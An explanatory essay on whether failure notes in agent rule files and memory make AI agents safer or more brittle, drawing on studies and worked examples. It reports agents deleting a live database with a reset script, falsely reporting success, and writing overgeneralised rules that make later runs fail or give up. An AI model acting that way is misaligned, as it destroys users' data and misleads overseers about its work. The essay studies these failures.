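# Whether accumulated failure notes make deployed AI agents safer or more brittle

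## What failure notes are and how agents use them

A failure note is an instruction or memory written down because something went wrong earlier. People who run AI agents write these notes to keep the next run from repeating the last run's mistake, and some agents write their own. The notes accumulate in plain text files that the agent reads before or during its work. Whether accumulated notes make an agent safer or more brittle is still an open question, partly because they can do both.

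### Agents, context and forgetting

An AI agent is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that uses tools in a loop. Many engineers now share this definition, which appears in *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The model receives text and produces more text, which may include a request to open a file or run a command. A surrounding program carries out the request and appends the result to the text, and the model continues from there until the task is done.

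A model's context is everything it can read at a given step: the user's request, any standing instructions, the files it has opened, and the output of its commands. The context has a maximum size, and the model recalls details less accurately as the context fills, so Anthropic advises engineers to treat it as a finite resource.

The context is also the only place where a working agent picks up anything new. A model's parameters, the numbers set by training, normally stay fixed once the model is in use. *Memento-Skills* (2026) attributes this to the cost and complexity of continual updates, and notes that most agents therefore face an unfamiliar task with only what is in their parameters and whatever fits in the context. The context is lost when the session ends. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) lists what is usually lost with it, including the observations the agent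 gathered, the tool outputs it trusted and the sub-goals it gave up on. A correction that a user typed on Monday has no effect on Tuesday unless some piece of text carries it over. According to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a longer context window enlarges working memory but doesn't provide storage that lasts across sessions.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test. The agent concludes that the test database holds stale data and runs a script called `reset-db`, which empties every table. But the developer's settings point to the live database, so the script deletes the customer records. The developer restores a backup and then adds a one-line failure note, "Never run `reset-db`," to a file that the agent reads at the start of every session.

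Real failure notes look much the same. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, kept a ledger of 118 agent failures, nearly all from a six-week period, in a personal repository (a folder of files with a complete history of changes). In one, an agent quoted an old decision from a log although a newer entry had reversed it. The remedy was a written rule to check the newest entry first. In another, an agent ran a command that wiped notes not yet saved to the repository's history. That led to a small program that inspects each command before it runs and blocks destructive ones. Such a program is enforcement, a technical check that works whether or not the agent heeds a note. Of the 118 failures, 23 led to a new or edited written rule and 38 to code or configuration. For the other 57, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi only corrected the faulty document. Those proportions reflect one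 person's habits, but they show that a note is only one of several possible responses to a mistake.

### Rule files and agent memory

Failure notes carry over from one session to the next in rule files and agent memory. A rule file is a text file of standing instructions that an agent reads at the start of a session, and people write most of it. It is usually named CLAUDE.md, for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, or AGENTS.md, an open format that various coding agents share. Agent memory consists of notes that the agent itself writes in one session and reads in later ones.

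Claude Code uses both CLAUDE.md, which the user maintains, and agent memory. In its documentation, Anthropic recommends adding to CLAUDE.md when Claude makes the same mistake a second time, or when a code review catches something Claude should have known about the project. Agent memory is on by default in local sessions, and the agent itself saves four kinds of notes: facts about the user, feedback, the state of the project, and pointers to outside information. Most failure notes are feedback, which covers corrections from the user and approaches the user has confirmed. So it seems that a mistake nobody corrects will often leave no note.

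Some notes are always-loaded, meaning they enter the context of every session. Others are on-demand, and the agent or the program around it fetches them only when they seem relevant.

| Where the note sits | Who usually writes it | When it enters the context |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation-wide CLAUDE.md | Administrators | Start of every session, before the files below |
| A user's personal CLAUDE.md | The user | Start of every session, after the organisation's file |
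| Project CLAUDE.md, or by default AGENTS.md where there is no CLAUDE.md | The project's team | Start of every session, after the user's file |
| CLAUDE.local.md | One developer, privately | Start of every session, after the project file in the same folder |
| CLAUDE.md in a subfolder, or a rule tied to certain file paths | The project's team | When the agent opens or edits a matching file |
| MEMORY.md, the index of agent memory | The agent | Start of every session, but only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes |
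| Topic files of agent memory | The agent | When the agent decides to open them |

Claude Code loads instruction files from the broadest to the most specific and joins them into one long text, in which a later file does not cancel an earlier one. Anthropic warns that if a user's rule and a project's rule conflict, Claude may follow either, whereas in many configuration systems the more specific rule wins. Claude Code also strips comments of a certain form out of CLAUDE.md before loading it. Maintainers can therefore record the incident behind a rule without using up context, but the agent then gets the rule without its history.

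Anthropic says Claude treats both kinds of text as "context, not enforced configuration". Claude receives the contents of CLAUDE.md as a user message after the system prompt (the operator's instructions at the start of the context), and Anthropic does not guarantee strict compliance, especially with vague instructions. For an action that must never happen, the company points users to permission settings or to a hook, a command that Claude Code runs automatically at a fixed point, such as just before the agent uses a tool. In the invented case, the note "Never run `reset-db`" makes a second accident less likely. A hook that rejects the command would prevent one, unless the script were renamed.

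### How common rule files are, and what is in them

The best count so far covers open-source software. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) examined the 22,854 active repositories on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, that used one of thirteen programming languages and had at least 1,000 stars (users' bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity). On 16 October 2026, 26.3% of them had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in their top folder. Among the 89 repositories with more than 100,000 stars, the share was 59.6%. The median project's instructions were 818 words long, and one project in ten had more than about 3,000 words.

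Nearly every set of instructions contains rules, and most of the rules are about routine software development. At least one rule on code conventions and quality appears in 74.4% of the sets, on building and delivering the software in 72.6%, on the agent's workflow and conduct in 67.3%, and on testing in 60.2%. The most common specific subject, present in just under half of the sets, is checking the work before declaring it done. These figures are somewhat uncertain because language models sorted the statements into subjects. When Zarzycki classified 60 statements without seeing the models' answers, he agreed with the best-matching model on the subject area of exactly half, and with the other models on fewer. Rules against serious harm still seem to be a minority. Using an older set of categories and correcting for the model's tendency to over-label, Zarzycki estimated that 28% of files contain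 anything on security.

How many of these rules are failure notes? Nobody has counted, and the files make it hard to count. Zarzycki found that 74.0% of directives come with no reason, and that only 10.8% of repositories cite an incident or other evidence anywhere in their instructions. The true share of projects with failure notes is probably much higher than that. A good illustration is systemd's *AGENTS.md*, the rule file of the software that starts and supervises services on most Linux systems. Its opening lines tell contributors to add an instruction only if they have seen an agent "mess up that particular bit of logic in practice". The rules that follow forbid agents to compile individual files, for example, or to cut short the output of a test run. A couple of them carry a brief technical reason. None names the incident behind it, and without the opening lines a reader could not tell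 them from ordinary house style. (The file also contains a project policy on disclosing AI-written code, which looks like an exception to its own entry requirement.)

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites a survey by Cai and colleagues in which 78% of developers reported changing rules to correct an AI's errors, most often by adding a prohibition. Four in five of the instruction sets in Zarzycki's census had changed since they were created, and rule files tend to grow as they age.

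### The practitioners' case

Failure notes are meant for agents that forget between sessions. If an agent begins each session with the same parameters and an empty context, whatever caused last week's mistake is still there this week. The developer can either correct the agent by hand again or write the correction down once. A line of text is easy to write and takes effect in the next session, with no retraining.

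Mitchell Hashimoto, who develops the terminal program Ghostty, has given the best-known version of this. *My AI Adoption Journey* (Hashimoto, 2026) describes a habit of "harness engineering", where the harness is everything around the model that shapes what it does. Whenever an agent makes a mistake, Hashimoto builds something to prevent the agent from repeating it. For simple errors, such as running the wrong command or finding the wrong programming interface, Hashimoto adds a line to AGENTS.md. Every line in one Ghostty rule file is based on an agent's bad behaviour, and Hashimoto says the file "almost completely resolved them all".

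Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, described a similar practice inside Anthropic in early 2026. InfoQ's *Inside the Development Workflow of Claude Code's Creator* (2026) reports that each team there documents mistakes in a CLAUDE.md file, and that Cherny often adds lessons while reviewing colleagues' proposed changes. The file was about 2,500 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). Anthropic's support pages tell users to add one line once Claude has got something wrong twice.

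Hashimoto's report is worth taking seriously because it comes from someone who watched the same agents repeat errors and then stop. But it is one developer's impression of one project, with no counts and no comparison against a run without the file. The errors mostly had short, stable fixes, such as using one command instead of another. Hashimoto also doesn't rely on notes alone. The same post recommends programmed tools, such as scripts that take screenshots or run a chosen set of tests, to help an agent detect its own errors, and these tools may account for some of the improvement.

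Failure notes resemble the lessons-learned systems that many organisations built earlier because they lose knowledge when staff retire or move to another project. Such a system consists of a procedure and a database for recording, sharing and applying lessons from experience. NASA has one, as do armed forces, companies and hospitals. The steps are quite similar to those for agents. Somebody works out why something went wrong and writes a lesson, which then has to reach a different person on a different job and change what that person does. The largest difference is that an engineer may never open the database, whereas an always-loaded note is in front of the agent in every session, relevant or not. Human organisations have also had decades to find out where this process fails, while most of the evidence on agents dates from 2025 and 2026.

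### What "safer" and "more brittle" mean

An agent with notes is safer than the same agent without them if it takes fewer harmful actions in total, counting those in situations that none of the notes describe. It is more brittle if it fails more often when conditions differ from those of the incident a note records. Leaving legitimate work undone counts as failure, so an agent that refuses everything would still be brittle.

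The note "Never run `reset-db`" prevents a repeat of the original failure if the agent leaves the script alone next week. It helps more if the agent also starts checking which database it is connected to before other risky operations, but the note doesn't mention that check. The note can also block useful work. If the team gives every developer a disposable database, on which `reset-db` is the proper first step, an agent that obeys the note will patch the data by hand, slowly and perhaps wrongly. And if somebody renames the script `fresh-db`, the note no longer matches the script's name, and the live tables are exposed to the same harm again.

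In their survey of agents with lasting memory, Ding and colleagues describe how stored text in general can go wrong. An agent can replay a skill drawn from one success in a situation the skill no longer fits, and a summary written months ago can override fresh evidence because it is retrieved more strongly. They do not say how often these failures occur.

One condition that can change is the model itself. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it approached its context limit, so the company's engineers built context resets into the harness. Such a fix rests on an assumption about what a model cannot do, which may no longer hold for a better model. Failure notes often contain the same kind of assumption, usually without naming the model.

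A list of failure notes can make an agent both safer and more brittle. If most of the agent's work resembles the work that led to the notes, well-chosen prohibitions may reduce the total number of harmful actions while making the agent worse at unfamiliar tasks. A developer who counts only repeated mistakes will see the improvement but miss the decline on unfamiliar tasks. To see both, someone has to test the agent with and without the notes on the same held-out tasks, which played no part in producing the notes.

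## How an incident becomes a rule, and how the rule comes out wrong

To turn an incident into a failure note, somebody reconstructs what happened, settles on a cause, states a lesson, and rewrites the lesson as an instruction, although few people do these steps separately. In the invented case of the deleted customer records, the developer could blame the script, the settings that pointed to the live database, the agent's failure to check the connection, or whoever left credentials for that database on a development machine. "Never run `reset-db`" makes sense only if the script is the cause. A developer who blamed the credentials would have revoked them and might not have touched the rule file.

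### Errors at each step

In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents carry out these steps by themselves. They gave each agent an empty memory and a series of tasks that the same model had already failed in all three attempts, and let it write notes only after failed attempts. Three paid annotators then compared failed attempts with the agent's reflections and the resulting notes, and sorted the errors into four types that roughly match the four steps. The agents had a harder job than most developers do, because nobody told them that an attempt had failed.

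A reconstruction goes wrong when the agent credits something that contributed to the failure. Zhao and colleagues call this error false success. In a simulated household, an agent had 30 steps to find a statue and look at it under a desk lamp. It spent the first 20 going through all ten drawers. Then it saw the statue on the first shelf it tried, left it there, and ran out of steps while looking for the lamp. The agent described this search as a success in its note and recommended finishing one type of container before starting on another.

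People who write notes have a different handicap, because they usually know how the incident ended. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975), Fischhoff found that people who had learned an outcome judged it to have been more likely all along. They also overestimated what they would have known without being told, and were largely unaware that knowing the outcome had influenced them. A developer who has just restored a backup will probably find the danger of `reset-db` more obvious than it was before the incident, and may call the agent careless for missing something it had no way of seeing.

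Misattribution means overlooking the real cause or inventing one. An agent on a shopping site had to open the category "Cabinets, Racks & Shelves". It opened "Racks, Shelves & Drawers" instead, judged it close enough and reported success. Its note was to confirm its location from the page's navigation trail and active filters. But the agent had already checked its location and correctly identified the page. Its mistake was accepting a page whose name didn't match the one in the request.

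An agent can diagnose a failure correctly and still write the wrong rule. In a simulated online shop, an agent has to click "Back to Search" on a results page before it can start a new search. One agent skipped the click, got an error, and correctly worked out why. But it then wrote a note telling agents to go back from every results page, whatever they wanted to do there. An agent that followed this note would never open a product. Zhao and colleagues use the term "distortion" for cases where an observation loses its conditions or becomes more certain when an agent writes it down.

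The last type, harmful guidance, is an unsupported judgement written as a direct order. After one failed call in a simulated telephone-support job, an agent wrote a note saying to stop and transfer customers to a human if they cannot find a setting after three explanations. A single call can't establish that three is the right number. Two later runs followed the note, and both failed. In one, the customer was asking for step-by-step directions, and six required actions remained when the agent gave up. In the other, the agent had caused the confusion by presenting internal diagnostic commands as items on the phone's menu. Zhao and colleagues did not rerun these calls without the note, so both might have failed anyway.

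The table gives the percentage of reviewed updates (new or edited notes) that contained each error. ReasoningBank stores short written memories, SkillOpt revises a single skills document, and Evo-Harness keeps guidance sorted by topic. Qwen3.5-27B is a mid-sized open model from Alibaba, and GPT-5.6 Sol is a much stronger model from OpenAI, though no longer its newest.

| Tasks | Model and method | False success | Misattribution | Distortion | Harmful guidance |
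|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | Qwen3.5-27B, ReasoningBank | 41.3 | 46.5 | 32.6 | 35.5 |
| Household | Qwen3.5-27B, SkillOpt | 43.8 | 39.7 | 28.8 | 37.0 |
| Household | Qwen3.5-27B, Evo-Harness | 29.9 | 38.6 | 31.5 | 36.2 |
| Household | GPT-5.6 Sol, Evo-Harness | 21.2 | 31.0 | 25.7 | 23.9 |
| Customer service | Qwen3.5-27B, ReasoningBank | 34.0 | 53.2 | 29.8 | 42.6 |
| Customer service | Qwen3.5-27B, SkillOpt | 37.8 | 48.6 | 35.1 | 43.2 |
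| Customer service | Qwen3.5-27B, Evo-Harness | 27.9 | 44.2 | 34.9 | 32.6 |
| Customer service | GPT-5.6 Sol, Evo-Harness | 31.7 | 39.0 | 19.5 | 26.8 |
| Online shop | Qwen3.5-27B, SkillOpt | 43.3 | 31.3 | 23.9 | 38.8 |
| Online shop | Qwen3.5-27B, Evo-Harness | 28.2 | 32.4 | 23.9 | 36.6 |
| Online shop | GPT-5.6 Sol, Evo-Harness | 19.7 | 24.6 | 26.2 | 23.0 |

Misattribution reached 53.2% for Qwen3.5-27B with ReasoningBank on customer service. With the same method, GPT-5.6 Sol had the lower error rate in ten of twelve comparisons, but it still got the cause wrong in 39.0% of its customer-service updates. Differences of a few points mean little here, because the customer-service percentages are consistent with samples of only about 37 to 47 updates each, and Zhao and colleagues don't report how often the annotators agreed. A developer who knows that an attempt failed should avoid most false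 successes, but that knowledge is less help in finding out why it failed. Correct notes are not enough either, since agents that kept only hand-verified notes still did little better on new tasks.

### When the decision was sound

In all these examples the agent had done something wrong, but sometimes a good choice fails by chance. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, gives a sample task in which an agent exports sales records every night through one of two tools, Ellery or Zanric. Ellery succeeded in 202 of its last 240 runs and Zanric in 145 of 240. The agent picks Ellery, and the run fails with a temporary server error.

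The failure lowered Ellery's success rate from 84.2% to 83.8% (202 of 241 runs), while Zanric's is still 60.4%. Over the next hundred runs, Ellery would probably fail about 16 times and Zanric about 40, so a note that made the agent switch to Zanric would cause about 24 extra failures. If the tools don't change, Ellery would have to fail 95 times in a row before its success rate fell below Zanric's.

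The calculation assumes that one failure has no bearing on the next run. If a tool can break and stay broken, a single failure is evidence of a breakdown. A broken tool always fails and a healthy Ellery fails about one time in six, so one failure multiplies the odds of a breakdown by about six. Switching is then worthwhile only if the probability of a breakdown was above roughly 6% before the failure. A probability that high would be strange for a tool with a stable record over many months, but not for a service that went live last week.

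People tend to judge a decision by how it turned out rather than by what the decision-maker could know at the time, which psychologists call outcome bias. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested for it by giving people all the relevant information the decision-maker had. In their first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a bypass operation for a 55-year-old man, knowing that 8% of patients die from it. The students' average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Baron and Hershey afterwards asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count, and the seven who said no had also shown the bias.

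Four further experiments found the bias, including one about gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where participants had no reason to suspect that the gambler knew more than they did. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the first experiment online with 692 people, using separate groups for good and bad outcomes, and found a larger effect. The effect appeared even among participants who said outcomes should not matter.

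Outcomes can still be proper evidence. If a judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is a reason to suspect a bad decision. And if the odds are unknown, each result is evidence about them. In Baron and Hershey's example, you learn nothing about the share of red cards in an ordinary deck by drawing a red one, but you do learn something if the deck's composition is unknown. The failed export is like a draw from the ordinary deck, because the record already holds 480 runs. The `reset-db` accident is different because one run, together with a look at the script, is enough to establish that the script empties whatever database it is connected to.

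### Chance failures in agents' notes

Nakayashiki tested whether language models write lessons based on bad luck. Each of 256 invented tasks offered two tools, one with a recorded success rate of 80–93% and one with 50–70%. Nakayashiki scripted earlier runs in which an agent used the better or the worse tool and either succeeded or met a temporary error, covering all four combinations. A model read the run and wrote a lesson, following ReasoningBank's instructions. A fresh session of the same model then received the full record, the result of the previous run and one memory item, and named the tool it would call first. Nakayashiki fixed and published the analysis plan before the main experiment, which covered 11 models and produced 90,084 valid answers.

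After the better tool failed by chance, models that had the lesson from that failure chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time. With the same record but either an irrelevant note or a lesson written from a success, they did so 0.4% of the time. When the previous run had succeeded, the rate with the failure lesson was 0.2%, so it took both a fresh failure and the lesson to change the models' choices much. Lucky successes did much less damage than chance failures. After the worse tool succeeded by luck, models chose it again 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note.

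Models varied widely around the average. The table shows how often each chose the worse tool after a chance failure of the better one. Two columns cover lessons written under altered instructions. For the "judge the decision" version, Nakayashiki added three sentences asking the writer to consider only what was known before the outcome. The "no change needed" version used one instruction for both successes and failures, which let the writer reply that nothing had to change.

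| Model | Lesson, usual instructions | Lesson, "judge the decision" | Lesson, "no change needed" | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0% |
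| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 11 | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

Some models evidently recognise when a failure is due to chance. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote in one lesson that "One failure is expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)" and recommended staying with the better tool. After a failed backup, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that an agent should fall back on the other tool within the same run, which is reasonable advice. But the next Qwen session used this advice to choose its first tool for a new run. A reasonable lesson can therefore still do harm when a reader applies it too broadly. Each model read only its own lessons, so the experiment can't show whether the writing or the reading was more often at fault.

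Some choices of the worse tool may have been reasonable. In half of the tasks, the record stated that failures were independent one-off events, and the lesson raised the rate of choosing the worse tool by about 4 percentage points. In the other half, which lacked that statement, the rise was about 18 points. The 4-point rise is the better estimate of plain error, because a model without the statement could reasonably suspect a continuing fault, even if it was rather quick to give up on a long record.

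The "no change needed" version had the lowest average, 3.1%, but it differs from the usual instructions in two ways at once, and it hardly helped Mistral Large 4. ReasoningBank's usual instruction after a failure is to reflect on why the attempt failed and how to prevent that in future. Nakayashiki suggests that this wording makes models look for a fault where there is none, but hasn't tested the idea. A developer who asks an agent what to add to CLAUDE.md "so that this never happens again" also assumes there is a fault to fix.

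It is uncertain how far the result carries over to working agents. The tasks were artificial, each model read a single lesson once, and no tool ever ran. All the failures were temporary, so the experiment can't rule out that the "no change needed" option might also lead models to overlook a tool that is really broken. Nakayashiki also didn't test a note that only restated the failure, so being reminded of the failure a second time might account for part of the effect. But the models could check the lesson against the full record. An agent with a rule file often has only the rule, so I expect bad luck to do more harm there, although no experiment has tested this.

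Anthropic advises waiting for a second failure before adding a line to CLAUDE.md. This filters out some failures that were only bad luck, but not many when failures are common. A tool that fails one time in six will fail twice in 12 runs on average.

### Superstition and small samples

Organisations had this problem long before agents did. In *Organizational Learning*, a research review, Levitt and March (1988) describe superstitious learning, in which people feel sure they have learned something but are wrong about how actions and results are connected. It is common where results hardly depend on what anyone does. An organisation that succeeds whatever it does becomes attached to its early routines, while one that fails whatever it does keeps changing its routines in search of one that works. An agent given tasks beyond its ability will likewise write note after note, none of which has to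 be true. Zhao and colleagues chose only tasks that the model had failed three times, which may be part of why they found so many errors.

Levitt and March also observe that routines pass on "the lessons, but not the history" to people who weren't there. Most rules in agents' files don't include a reason, so a later reader can't tell whether a rule is based on 240 runs or on one bad night. Levitt and March don't estimate how common superstitious learning is. They still conclude that organisations do learn from experience, and that the alternatives to learning lead to mistakes too.

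The rarest accidents are often the ones most worth preventing, and nobody can wait for a large sample of them. According to Levitt and March, disputes over responsibility and liability make these events even harder to interpret. In *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) argue that organisations can still learn from such events, but concede that the methods organisations use guarantee neither agreement nor valid knowledge. They discuss both examining an event in more detail and from more points of view, and adding events that nearly happened or could have happened. Levitt and March had already pointed out that some of these hypothetical histories will be wrong.

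Both strategies would improve the note about the deleted records. The developer can explain the accident without statistics by looking closely at the script and the settings, and can then ask which other commands could have reached the live database from the same machine. The answer leads to a note about checking the connection, or to separate credentials. Either would cover scripts that have not yet caused damage.

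Developers can also restore a copy of the starting state and run the same task again, which accident investigators can rarely do. Zhao and colleagues used three attempts per task to screen out tasks that an agent might solve by luck on a retry. At its recorded failure rate, Ellery would fail three times in a row by chance only about once in 250 tries. Three reruns are therefore an easy way to tell bad luck from a persistent fault, although somebody still has to find the fault.

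## Whether lessons from failures help on new tasks

A developer can check a failure note by running the failed task again. If the task now succeeds, the note may have fixed that failure. To learn whether the note helps with anything else, the developer has to run held-out tasks with and without it.

### Two tests of a note

An agent can succeed on a retry without help from a failure note, because its behavior varies from one run to the next. In *MemDev-Bench*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 133 programming tasks that a coding agent had failed in at least two of three runs. When the same agent tried them again without notes, it solved 35.3% of them. If a developer had added a note before that attempt, they would probably have attributed those successes to the note.

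A note can also fix the old task by recording its answer. "The statue is on the first shelf" would have helped the household agent described earlier, but it is useless in any other house. Sometimes the recorded answer is wrong for the next task. In *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), agents played puzzle games with several levels. In all three runs of one game, Claude Opus 5 wrongly assumed that a control had the same direction in level five as in level four. Replaying level four could not have exposed the mistake, because the direction was correct there.

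The answer to an old task doesn't help on a held-out one. Luck affects runs with and without notes alike, so a difference between them over many tasks is evidence that the notes contain something general.

### Repairs that don't carry over

Zhao and colleagues ran both tests. Their main experiment used the same three note-keeping methods as their error analysis, with ten models and four environments (the simulated household, customer service, the online shop and a group of working websites), though not in every combination. Each agent went through up to 200 previously failed tasks in the household, 50 in customer service, 80 in the shop and 30 on each of four websites. After each update to its notes, the agent had one retry at each task that update was based on. At several points, the researchers also froze the notes and ran the agent on a fixed set of 27 to 134 held-out tasks, depending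 on the environment.

With the notes, agents solved some tasks they had previously failed, including between 3.5% and 15.4% of those they retried on the websites. Scores on held-out tasks mostly stayed the same or fell. The table shows six results from the websites and the shop. The shop's score measures how well a purchase matched the request, and the others are success rates.

| Held-out tasks | Model and method | Without notes | With the final notes |
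|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | Qwen3.5-4B, ReasoningBank | 25.9% | 7.4% |
| Forum | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, ReasoningBank | 55.6% | 48.1% |
| Shop administration | DeepSeek V4 Pro, ReasoningBank | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| Online shop | GPT-5.6 Sol, Evo-Harness | 31.1% | 23.8% |
| Online shop | GLM-5.1, SkillOpt | 27.4% | 27.7% |
| Online shop | Qwen3.5-27B, SkillOpt | 21.6% | 32.2% |

Individual rows of the table are weak evidence. The forum has only 27 held-out tasks, and the agent attempted each one once per checkpoint, so the fall from 55.6% to 48.1% is a difference of two tasks. The overall pattern is stronger evidence, because most of the website combinations ended at or below their starting point and the household and customer-service results look similar. SkillOpt produced the clearest gain in the table. It accepts a change only if the score improves on a separate set of validation tasks, a check that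 hardly any rule file has.

Zhao and colleagues extended the household run to 800 failed tasks for three models and all three methods, but the added experience didn't close the gap. Qwen3.5-27B with Evo-Harness declined further on held-out tasks, and Qwen3.5-4B with SkillOpt levelled off, although both still repaired some of the old failures.

Wrong diagnoses only partly explain why failure notes may not help on new tasks. In five combinations of model, method and environment, Zhao and colleagues deleted every note they could not verify by hand. The agents then repaired slightly more of their old failures, but in four of the five combinations, their final scores on held-out tasks were still no better than with no notes. The correct notes were tied to particular steps and conditions of the tasks they came from.

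### Successful runs as a source, and a confound

Zhao and colleagues then varied what Qwen3.5-27B could learn from. Notes from successful runs raised scores on held-out tasks more than notes from failures did, and a mixture usually fell in between. Showing the agent the official grader's verdict on its failures helped only a little, even though the verdict sometimes listed the expected actions. Letting the agent return to the failed task and explore for ten more turns also helped a little, and allowing 20 turns added little more.

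Their explanation is that a failure shows what went wrong, whereas a success shows a complete sequence of actions that works. This is plausible because, if only one route out of ten is right, a note that rules out one wrong route still leaves nine to choose from.

But the comparison also changed the difficulty of the tasks. The successful runs came from tasks that the model had solved in all three attempts, and the failed runs from tasks that it had failed in all three. An agent that never gets close to a solution may have little to write down, even if notes from failures can be useful in other cases. Two other studies make this explanation more likely. One of them, *SEAR* (2026), tested agents that control robots and found that an inherited library of skills and beliefs helps most when a model succeeds sometimes but not reliably, and adds little when the model almost always fails.

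*GEPA-Curator* (2026) traces a bad rule to its source. After the agent failed two tasks from a group labelled impossible, the system that rewrites its instructions added a rule to explore exhaustively. Before the rule, the agent had found a guide to web accessibility documents in five actions. With the rule, it wandered through sections of the site and failed the task. The average score rose, so anyone looking only at the average would have missed this failure and kept the rule.

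Zhao and colleagues give strong evidence about failure notes that an agent writes, without knowing the outcome, about tasks beyond its ability. Their experiment provides less evidence about what happens when a developer corrects a competent agent's occasional mistakes.

### Where failures do help

*Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) tested something closer to occasional slips. GPT-5.5 handled 200 requests for each of four invented users, and each request required it to find suitable tools through a search function and call them correctly. After every 20 requests, the model reflected on its runs and revised two lists of at most ten notes each, one about what had worked and one about what hadn't. Every request was new to the agent, but the mix of subjects stayed the same. Each condition covered 720 requests, excluding the first 20 for each user, when the agent had no notes yet.

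| Notes | Needed tools found | Correct tool calls | Turns per request | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2% | 50.5% | 6.1 | 68.1% |
| From failures | 81.0% | 49.0% | 6.3 | 71.0% |
| From successes | 78.7% | 56.2% | 5.4 | 72.2% |
| Both | 81.1% | 53.7% | 5.5 | 73.2% |

All three kinds of notes raised the share of correct answers by more than chance would explain, but the differences among them were too small to rank them. The notes had clearer effects on how the agent worked. Failure notes made it search more widely, and success notes made it finish sooner. In one request that needed ten pieces of evidence, the agent without notes ran a single search and chose 20% of the right tools. With either kind of note it chose 80%, but it took ten turns with failure notes and five with success notes. Counting the tokens used to write them, failure notes more than doubled the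 weighted token use per request, from 70,400 to 153,600.

The most likely reason failures helped here, but not in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, is that a failure here was a single tool call that returned an explicit error message, often in the middle of an otherwise successful run. The agent knew exactly what had failed and could often see which call worked next. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

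*Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar split. Rules of thumb from failures improved performance on search tasks by 14.3% over the baseline, because they ruled out strategies that don't work. Those from successes did best on tasks that required carrying out a series of actions, with a gain of 9.0%. Rules from failures gave the best overall score.

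How a lesson is written also matters. *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions they had to look up in Wikipedia. Half the questions had no valid answer. The agents built their notes from 200 questions and then attempted 400 others. A joint score weighted correct answers at 70% and sensible responses to unanswerable questions, such as refusals, at 30%. The table compares notes from successes and failures, written either as a principle (a one-sentence strategy or warning) or as a compact account of what the agent did.

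| Model | No notes | Principles from successes | Principles from failures | Accounts of successes | Accounts of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41.55 | 43.52 | 46.90 | 47.80 | 43.80 |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.98 | 39.22 | 41.03 | 48.35 | 39.53 |

Principles worked better when they came from failures, while accounts of runs worked better when the runs had succeeded. A plausible reason is that a warning needs only something to avoid, but an account of a failed run gives the agent a bad example to copy. The failure principles helped only DeepSeek, though, and Qwen scored slightly worse with them than with no notes.

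Even the gains that Tan and colleagues found did not carry over reliably. When agents used notes from one collection of questions on another, the effect on the joint score ranged from a loss of 3.4 points to a gain of 4.0. The notes often made agents more cautious, which increased sensible refusals but could also reduce correct answers.

### Counting what notes break

An average can hide losses, as it did with the exhaustive-search rule. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, therefore measure gain and regression separately. They run each task three times without notes and take the majority outcome as the baseline. Gain is the probability that the agent, given notes, succeeds on a task it usually failed without them, and regression is the probability that it fails on one it usually solved. Some regression occurs by chance. When they reran the agent without notes,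 it failed 9.7% of the tasks it usually solved.

The same study also compared notes from failed runs, successful runs, and both, on a crafting game (PlanCraft) and a set of simulated science experiments (ScienceWorld). Agents scored higher with notes from failures than with notes from successes, the opposite of what Zhao and colleagues found, and scored highest with notes from both. The failed runs came from ordinary attempts at training tasks, and the agent didn't have to fail a task three times for it to be included, so difficulty may again explain the disagreement. The note-writing model was also told which runs had failed, but that can't be the whole explanation, because adding the grader's verdict improved Zhao and colleagues' results only slightly.

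Agents using notes from failures alone also had the highest regression rates, at 9.3% in the crafting game and 9.4% in the science experiments. When agents could open the original run behind each note, the rates fell to 7.1% and 8.9%. The drop in the science experiments is half a percentage point on a hundred test tasks, which is too small to be much evidence of an improvement.

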